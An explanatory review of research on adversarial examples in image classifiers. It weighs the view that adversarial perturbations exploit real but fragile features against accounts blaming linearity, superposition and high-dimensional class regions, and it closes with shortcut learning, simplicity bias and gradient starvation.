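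Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently. They used the network trained on robustified photos as the filter for a second round of rebuilding, and the resulting pictures resembled those from an ordinary network, which suggests that fragile features had come back. They think robust features are themselves built from fragile ones, so a dataset that contains robust features also contains fragile ones, and an ordinarily trained network can learn them again. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had similarly proposed that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless accidents of the dataset. If so, the patterns are less foreign to people than the relabelling experiment suggests.

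### Why perturbations transfer

The theory would also explain why perturbations transfer between models. Two networks trained on similar photos should learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features would mislead both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-target photos they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that reached higher accuracy on ordinary photos after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. With only five designs, the pattern is no more than suggestive. Engstrom and colleagues add that the pattern also fits the perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran, one of their critics, designed not to transfer, because a new network could learn nothing useful from them.

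Crawford and colleagues used transfer to measure how much a perturbation depends on the network it was made to attack. They trained four more copies of the network from different random seeds and compared the copies' joint output before and after each perturbation. If that output moved by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, they counted the perturbation as mainly exploiting a quirk of the attacked network. Among successful attacks that changed each number by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% fell below this threshold. With up to 8 steps, only 0.2% did. So the theory seems to cover the larger perturbations better than the smallest ones. The measure relies on the assumption that whatever the copies share comes from the data, but copies with the same design and training could also share a flaw.

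### Whether visible features leak in

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the theory, with replies, in August 2019. One comment was that a network trained on random targets could still learn from features people can see. For example, a visible feature might have the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation might be able to shift it by only 0.1. When the labels are first assigned at random, the feature doesn't predict them, because half of the photos labelled "cat" show dogs. The attack then shifts the feature in each photo by 0.1 towards the new label. Afterwards the feature averages +0.1 among photos labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog", and the network can learn the right visible feature from this small difference.

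Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with a linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target CIFAR-10 photos, the classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary ones. The total to compare this with is 63.3%, the CIFAR-10 result, rather than the 88% Goh uses, which is for the ImageNet subset. Since guessing gives 10%, the leak accounts for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above guessing. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak as well. In a control consistent with this bound, Ilyas and colleagues made the random-target perturbations with an adversarially trained network, and the new network still reached 25.2%.

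With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. This would be expected, because the visible features point to the wrong class and a perturbation of 0.1 cannot reverse them. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-target version with this concern in mind, and Goh accepts that its result probably comes from fragile features. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for the theory than the higher figure of 63.3%.

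A second objection concerns the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one unrelated to the label can meet this definition, because the useful part predicts the label and an attacker can reverse the mixture by changing the useless part. Goh points out that such "contaminated" features would make networks vulnerable even if the photos contained no hidden pattern. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the formulas allow this but answer that the fixed-target result rules it out. If the attack had changed only the useless part, the useful part would still have pointed to the original class, and the new network would have learned the wrong labels. Goh accepts this argument.

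### Whether the new network only copies the old one

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it was right on 63.1% of test photos. He then used it to label all 50,000 training photos and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes scored 49.7% on ordinary test photos.

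Another version used a network that could read handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels read 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the labels carry information about the first network, and that the new network partly reconstructs it. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of copying distillation.

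Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network often has a different design, so it can't be copying the weights. It can copy the features that the first network used, but this fits their own claim, since copied features would not help on ordinary photos unless they were useful there. They suggest that a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because of the green background, and that its successor would then learn that green means frog, which is the same kind of shortcut as the snow. They also argue that if copying were enough, Nakkiran's perturbations would have worked too, because their labels also came from a trained network, yet the next network learned nothing from them.

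The reply answers the objection fairly well, but one of Wallace's demonstrations poses a problem for it. He gave 32 random points random labels and trained a small network that fitted all 32. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, classified 23 of the original points correctly. Because the labels were random, no feature of those points could have been useful for classifying new ones. This toy experiment used two-dimensional data, large perturbations and no new test points, whereas the photo experiments did use new test photos. Still, it shows that recovering some of a network's behaviour from its adversarial examples does not by itself establish that useful features exist.

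### Whether the features help under other kinds of training

Li and colleagues use a stricter test of whether a feature is real. They argue that a useful feature should help under different ways of learning, so they tried three that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same photo similarly. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They used the filter method to build sets of photos with only robust or only fragile features, trained a network on each set in each of the three ways, and then fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's representations. They divided the accuracy for each set by the accuracy the same learning method achieved with natural photos.

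On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the fragile ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set, the fragile features reached 0.645 under ordinary training with labels but 0.141 with a diffusion model. Adversarial examples transferred well between model designs trained with labels but poorly between ways of training. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

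Li and colleagues' result narrows the theory but does not refute it, because Ilyas and colleagues made a claim about networks trained to predict labels. Training without labels does not reward a network for learning a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting a label. The network will learn what fills most of the picture, which in the photos with fragile features is an unrelated scene. Li and colleagues also use the word "shortcut" in their conclusion, which brings the turtle and wolf cases closer together.

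### What people can see

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because only people divide predictive features into meaningful and meaningless ones. They assume that people do not perceive the fragile features. Several groups of psychologists and computer scientists have tested this assumption for adversarial images in general.

One approach is to ask people to guess the label a network gave an image. Besides the 3D objects described earlier, Zhou and Firestone used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar things such as bagels and pinwheels. When people chose between the network's label and a random one from the set, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Results were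 similar when participants were asked only what each picture was, so the agreement did not depend on being told to think like a machine.

But a round golden blob that looks a bit like a bagel is different from a photo with invisible changes. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in a well-known panda photo that a network labels "gibbon" after a tiny perturbation. They attribute this to the limits of eyesight and screens rather than to a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. The change is often too small to alter any displayed pixel.

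Dujmović and colleagues think that even the visible cases show little. In five experiments they varied which images people saw, which labels they could choose from, how the images had been made and what data the network had trained on. Once they controlled for these factors, agreement between people and the network fell to near chance. They conclude that participants had made educated guesses from superficial properties such as colour, helped by a short list of options. A network may also use colour, so these guesses could still reflect part of what influenced the network's classification, but they are weak evidence that people and networks see the same object.

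The other approach is to see whether a perturbation changes people's answers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photos for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had them choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network a first layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does.

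A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making a photo harder to read. To control for this, the researchers also tested the same perturbation upside down, which preserved its strength but almost never fooled the networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes. But only 22 of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs did worse with the upright version.

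In another condition, neither answer was right. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups of images, which a loss of image quality alone cannot explain.

These perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, or 40 when neither answer was right. Changes of this size are plainly visible and more than ten times the typical change in the relabelling experiment. Typical images from the experiment no longer fooled people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which have little time to act in 63 milliseconds, may protect people from adversarial perturbations, or may only make them vulnerable to different ones from those that fool networks.

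Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of a photo and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, though the photo contained no cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. So people are at least somewhat sensitive to changes of the size that Ilyas and colleagues used. But they showed only a preference in a forced choice, whereas the same changes make a network mistake one thing for another.

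Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo reported in 2023 that small perturbations made for ordinary networks hardly affected how people categorized images, but perturbations of the same size made for adversarially trained networks often changed it, and could steer people towards a chosen category. This is roughly what the theory predicts. If adversarial training removes most of the features that people cannot use, a perturbation that fools the resulting network has to alter something people can see.

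## The view that adversarial errors are flaws of the network

If adversarial perturbations are real patterns, the turtle error comes from the training photos, as the wolf error did. Other researchers blame adversarial errors largely on how a network computes its answer, which would make the two errors different in kind. Almost any learner could have picked up the snow rule from the wolf classifier's training photos, but a flaw in the computation could make a network mistake a turtle for a rifle even if its training photos contained no misleading pattern.

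### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made an early version of this argument. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. With weights $w$, picture $x$ and perturbation $\eta$, the score of the altered picture is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

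Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most $\epsilon$. The score rises most if every number changes by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. If the picture has $n$ numbers and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score then rises by

$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

The change to each number stays the same however many numbers there are, but the effect on the score grows with $n$.

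A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ numbers. Suppose the weights have size $m = 0.01$ and each number changes by $\epsilon = 1/255$, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The score rises by about 5.9 if every change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015. Suppose also that the score is the logarithm of the odds of "rifle", and the unaltered photo gets a probability of 1%. The aligned changes raise this to 79%, while the random ones leave it at about 1%. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so much less harmful than adversarial perturbations.

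Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for a simple attack to work, because designers prefer nearly linear components, which are easy to train. If so, an attacker needs only one calculation to find whether raising or lowering each input number would increase the loss, and can then move every number by $\epsilon$ in that direction. They tried this on handwritten digits with $\epsilon$ set to a quarter of the brightness range, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them readable. The error rate was 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, a type of deep network. Training the maxout network on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped. Its error rate on adversarial digits was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

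Changing the type of model made more difference. A radial basis function (RBF) network assigns a class high probability only when a picture is close to a learned example. It still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, against 97.6% for the maxout network. Both models had learned from the same digits, so the difference comes from how they compute. But when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models of this kind, every one that resisted perturbations fitted its training data poorly. They write that one may conclude that "the model families we use are intrinsically flawed".

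The argument would also explain transfer. If all networks trained on a task resemble the linear classifier for that task, changing an input in the same directions should cause errors in all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for the maxout network and tested them on other models. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

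*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of the linear argument. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible pictures and change slope at the borders between regions. The strict version of the argument requires a photo and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. The test refuted this version, because the two lay in different regions and the network changed slope more often in the adversarial direction than in random ones. But a score can still climb fairly steadily across many borders, which is enough for small changes to add up. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise a different objection, that attacks that recalculate the direction after each small step work better than attacks that take one large step, whereas one step would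 be enough in a truly linear model.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

The linear argument does not settle whether the harmful directions correspond to anything in the photos. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that seem to depend only on the weights of one network. Nakkiran suspected that the standard attack, which takes repeated small steps towards the target class, also adds real features of that class to the picture. An attack that makes the network label a dog as an aeroplane, for instance, might make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky.

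To avoid such features, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and searched for an altered photo $x'$ that makes the following sum small:

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

$L$ is the loss, $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ is the target class, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are the extra networks, and $y$ is the true class. The first term is small when the attacked network predicts the target class, and the second is small when the extra networks still predict the true class. A feature that all the networks use would also mislead the extra networks and raise the second term, so the search steers away from it.

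Nakkiran tested this on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, and measured transfer on a newly trained network not used in the search. Nakkiran also repeated the relabelled-dataset experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, shifting the label of every altered photo to the next class.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
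| Fools the newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered photos, agrees with the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered photos, agrees with the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from Nakkiran's perturbations. It learned what people see in the photos, so it gave the shifted labels. The new network did learn something about the true classes from the standard attack, but the visible content still had more influence. Ilyas and colleagues had used smaller perturbations and found that these influenced the network more than the visible content did.

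Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Each picture is a white or black square, with every pixel coded as +1 or −1 and random noise of up to 0.1 added. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that uses overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on 10,000 squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every new square.

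The wrong labels appear to cause this vulnerability. To reproduce them, the network must label some white squares "black" even though they differ from the others only in their noise, so its output has to change sharply in response to tiny differences. After one pass through the training pictures, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the same network was still robust. Real photo collections also contain wrong labels, but the example cannot show how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from them.

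In reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but argued that fixing the bugs would not remove the examples that come from features. Nakkiran largely agrees, and concludes that the standard attack finds features but that bugs are also abundant.

Attacks exploit bugs mostly when the changes must be very small. By Crawford and colleagues' measure, 64% of successful attacks that changed each number by at most 1 step exploited a quirk of the attacked network, a larger share than at 3 or 8 steps. They also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, reduced the 64% to 28%, but did not increase the size of the perturbation needed to alter the features that separately trained networks share.

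Small random changes to a photo also usually remove the effect of a bug. Crawford and colleagues took altered photos and applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. The network still gave the target label 95% of the time for photos altered by the standard attack, but only 4% of the time for those altered by Nakkiran's method. In 86% of cases with Nakkiran's method, it returned to the right answer.

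The turtle fooled its network from most sides and in varied light, so it does not behave like one of these bugs. But Expectation Over Transformation searches specifically for textures that still fool the network under such changes, and Crawford and colleagues did not test whether a similar search could find a bug that does the same. The toaster sticker is a clearer case because it also fooled a network that Brown and colleagues had not used to design it, which a quirk of a single set of weights cannot explain.

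### More features than dimensions

Nakkiran's results show that networks have flaws of their own, but they don't explain how those flaws work. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the proposal to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who suggested in 2022 that superposition might help explain adversarial vulnerability.

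Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. On this account, each feature has its own direction in the space of such lists, and the layer's output is the sum

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the picture and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. To read off feature $j$, the network measures how far $h$ extends in the direction $v_j$:

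$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

If all directions are perpendicular, the last sum is zero. But a 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents 100 features in it, some of their directions must overlap, and the last sum is then interference from other features. A network can tolerate this when each feature is absent from most pictures, because only a few features interfere at once and a threshold can remove the small errors.

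An attacker can get past the threshold by changing many features slightly. Suppose the direction for "rifle" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, and the network ignores any rifle reading below 0.3. If an ordinary turtle photo contains two of those features at full strength, they add 0.2 to the reading, which the network ignores. An attacker who raises all 50 by only 0.1 adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which is above the threshold. Many small changes add up, as in the linear argument, but here the overlaps determine which changes matter. The result would look like noise to a person, because the 50 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with "rifle".

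*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests the idea on a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because the network packs more of them into its 20 units when the features are rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip.

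The relationship also held in reverse, since adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks compared, the average overlap was about half as large after adversarial training as after ordinary training. This result matters because making features rarer changes the inputs as well as the superposition, whereas adversarial training lowered superposition without changing how often features occurred.

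For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis have evidence in only one direction, because they could not set the amount of superposition directly. They could not measure it directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks on an ordinary photo also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the more accurate rebuilding, but the outputs of adversarially trained networks may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

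Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got results that conflict with a simple causal link. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features,

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity. If 100 features are equally active, $F$ is 100, and if one feature accounts for nearly all the activity, $F$ is close to 1. Adversarial training reduced this number by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes, but up to doubled it on tasks with two. Wider networks were also more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

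Networks can therefore become more robust while representing more features, at least by this measure. Neither group directly measured the overlaps inside ResNet-18, and the two groups trained it on different photos, so the conflict remains unresolved.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the problem of finding hidden features by studying a network's last layer, which has one known direction for each class. They began with a toy task in which a network must say which of several groups of inputs has the largest total. The perturbation that does most to turn the answer from class $s$ into class $t$ is proportional to

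$$W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the two class directions and the matrix $W_e$ describes how the inputs feed into the hidden units. An input should therefore change in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and the difference between the two classes. Perturbations from the standard attack closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the right answer.

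In this toy task, the transfer of attacks depended on whether separately trained networks arranged their features in the same way. When the inputs varied independently, each network learned its own arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 98% when the inputs tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, because the networks then learned nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with a narrow layer before the last one. In one example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlap among the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on other classes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was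 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. When the layer has room for every class, overlap explains little about attacks on CIFAR-10. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they have not found it to be necessary.

Their networks gave similar classes, such as cats and dogs, similar directions. If the same is true of rifles, revolvers and holsters, a push towards "rifle" would also raise the scores for "revolver" and "holster". The turtle's other wrong labels therefore fit the superposition account about as well as they fit the view that perturbations are real patterns.

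*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts. Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy network but multiplied 30 of the 100 input features by 6, to represent robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2, to represent non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, an ordinarily trained network dropped none. Elimadi infers that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same units.

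The experiment's design made this result likely. The attack's limit was a tenth of the inputs' average length, roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could have. Weak features are of little use to a network under such an attack. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but that explanation would need testing on image networks, as Elimadi acknowledges.

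### Pictures that only a network would recognise

Networks also give confident labels to pictures that show nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that a maxout network trained on handwritten digits gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98% of pictures of random noise. Salvatore and colleagues try to measure how many such pictures there are, and they think the answer explains adversarial examples. For a class $c$, they consider the set of all pictures to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

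$$\{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}$$

$D$ is the number of values in a picture. To sample from this set, they start with random noise, adjust it step by step to raise the probability of $c$, and stop when it exceeds 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and calculate how much the resulting pictures vary along each of $D$ perpendicular directions. If these variances are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, the effective number of dimensions, called the participation ratio, is

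$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Equal variance in three directions and none in the rest gives $d = 3^2/3 = 3$. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $d = 1.2^2/1.02$, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction. For the human side of the comparison, Salvatore and colleagues apply the same formula to natural photos of the class.

| Network | Values per picture | Dimensions of the network's set | Dimensions of natural photos |
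|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, Salvatore and colleagues used the set of pictures that closely matched a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". The set for a string of meaningless letters had about as many dimensions. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment".

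In a simplified model of the link to adversarial examples, the set of "cat" pictures is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions. Each dimension the ellipsoid does not extend into adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random picture. When $D$ is 3,072, these dimensions add about 509 if $d$ is 20 but only 2 if $d$ is 3,060. A second term depends on the size of the ellipsoid, and in a simulation the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rose. If the set fills nearly all dimensions, every picture of a dog or a truck has a "cat" picture close by.

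To test this, they compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most designed to resist attacks. Networks that classified more photos correctly under attack generally had lower-dimensional sets, and reaching those sets from random noise took larger changes. The most robust networks had sets of about 250 dimensions, still far above the 10 for natural photos. In one network that was right on 71% of photos under attack, samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked recognisably like deer, dogs and horses. But the relationship is loose, since another network was right on 43% of photos under attack even though its sets had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions.

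The comparison with people is uneven because natural photos are only some of the pictures in which people would recognise a cat. People would also recognise one in a drawing or a grainy photo, so the human set must be larger than the figure of 10 suggests.

The starting noise also affects the figures for networks. A million pictures of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. The standard networks' figures are almost the same, so their samples are probably still mostly the original noise, with a small change that made the network confident. In that case the participation ratio largely measures how small a change can fool the network, so it should fall as robustness rises. The threshold of 0.9 adds to the effect by selecting unusually clear examples for robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues note that these networks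 usually give correctly classified photos a probability of only 60 to 70%.

### Where the accounts are compatible

In the linear argument, small changes add up whatever the weights represent. The classifier in the earlier invented example of cats and dogs is linear because it averages 3,072 colour values, but the pattern it uses is real. Goodfellow and colleagues report something similar for a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A perturbation that followed the signs of its weights raised the error rate to 99%, yet people could not readily see how the perturbation related to 3s and 7s.

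Superposition is also compatible with the results of the relabelled-dataset experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation activates a combination of interfering features, each of which is useful on ordinary photos, so a network trained on the altered photos can learn from them. They did not test this explanation.

Salvatore and colleagues are less willing to combine the accounts. They argue that fragile features alone cannot explain why a robust network's whole set of pictures has fewer dimensions, and they see accepting such features as giving up on making machine vision resemble human vision. But a network that relies on faint patterns would presumably also give confident labels to noise containing those patterns, so both accounts could be true of the same network.

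Researchers disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it depends on the data and on the changes an attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Researchers could test this by training networks on the same photos but giving them different amounts of room for features. If the data cause the vulnerability, extra room should do little to reduce it. Extra room removed the vulnerability completely in the toy task, but that result cannot settle the disagreement, because every input in that task counted equally towards its class and there were no faint patterns to learn.

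## Whether the network learns the intended feature at all

A network that labels huskies on snow as wolves may have learned nothing about the animals, or it may have learned what both look like and still give more weight to the snow. The mistake looks the same in either case, but the fix depends on the cause. A network that lacks the intended feature has to learn it, whereas one that already has it may only need new weights in its last layer, which combines the features into a score for each class.

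There is evidence for two explanations of shortcut learning. In one, the easy cue keeps the network from learning the intended feature during training. In the other, the network learns both features, but its last layer relies on the wrong one.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give stark examples of crowding out. Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. They measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. One piece is enough if one class lies to the left of zero and the other to the right, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

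They then made pictures in which the top and bottom halves each predicted the label. One class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the bottom half was learnable. But four standard networks trained on the full pictures used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle with one from another picture chosen at random made almost no difference to their outputs, while replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance.

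Simplicity bias can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. In an artificial dataset, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex ones predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone got everything right, but networks trained on all the features relied on the simple one and scored about 95%.

Shah and colleagues suggest that this bias also contributes to adversarial errors. When they searched for one small perturbation that would fool a network on many of the digit-and-vehicle pictures, 99.3% of the permitted change went into the digit. A network that used both halves would have been harder to fool, because an attacker would have had to alter both. The turtle case is very different, though, because its network was trained on ordinary photos.

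### How confidence stops further learning

The number of straight pieces describes which feature wins, but not why learning one feature should prevent a network from learning another. One explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. A version of the wolf classifier with only two weights shows the mechanism. Let $a$ be +1 if the photo shows snow and −1 if not, let $b$ be +1 for a wolf's shape and −1 for a husky's, and let the label $y$ be +1 for "wolf" and −1 for "husky". The score and the loss are

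$$s = ua + vb, \qquad L = \ln(1 + e^{-ys})$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the shape's weight $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = -yb\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-ys}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose the shape always matches the label, so that $yb = 1$. Each photo then pushes $v$ upwards with a force of $1-p$, which is 0.5 before training. If snow also matches every label and the classifier learns it first, the force falls to 0.01 when $p$ reaches 0.99, and to 0.001 when $p$ reaches 0.999. The photos still contain the shape, but they hardly change its weight any more.

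This happens only if the snow feature starts out stronger, since two equally strong features would grow together. Suppose instead that the snow feature takes the values +10 and −10. Each step then changes its weight ten times as much as the shape's weight, and changes its contribution to the score a hundred times as much as the shape's. By the time $p$ reaches 0.99, the score is about 4.6, and the shape contributes less than 0.05 of it.

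A few exceptions change the outcome. If snow contradicts the label in 5% of photos, the best classifier based on snow alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 in the other photos and 0.05 in the exceptions. The average force on $v$ is then

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

This is about a fifth of its starting value, and half of it comes from the exceptions. It doesn't shrink further until the classifier learns the shape or memorises the exceptions, which a large network can do.

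Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training. Their proof covers two classes and two features whose effects on the training examples overlap slightly. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

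Making the first feature stronger therefore weakens the network's final response to the second. They compare this to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves, where a student who learns to follow the arrows has no reason to learn the game.

Their experiment on coloured digits is weaker evidence than it looks, because colour was a better cue than shape during training. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90% of the training pictures, while shape matched it only 75% of the time because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. In the test pictures, colour matched the label only 10% of the time, and an ordinary network reached 23.7% accuracy, against 73.0% for one trained on grey digits. The more telling result is that a penalty on large output scores, which limits the network's confidence, raised test accuracy to 68.4%, and the network trained this way had learned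 the colour as well as the shape.

### Predictive cues and available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is the probability that it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They made artificial data with an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a second cue whose predictivity and strength they could set separately. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which also uses the second cue to some extent.

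When two cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the second cue was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong as the first, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the more available cue.

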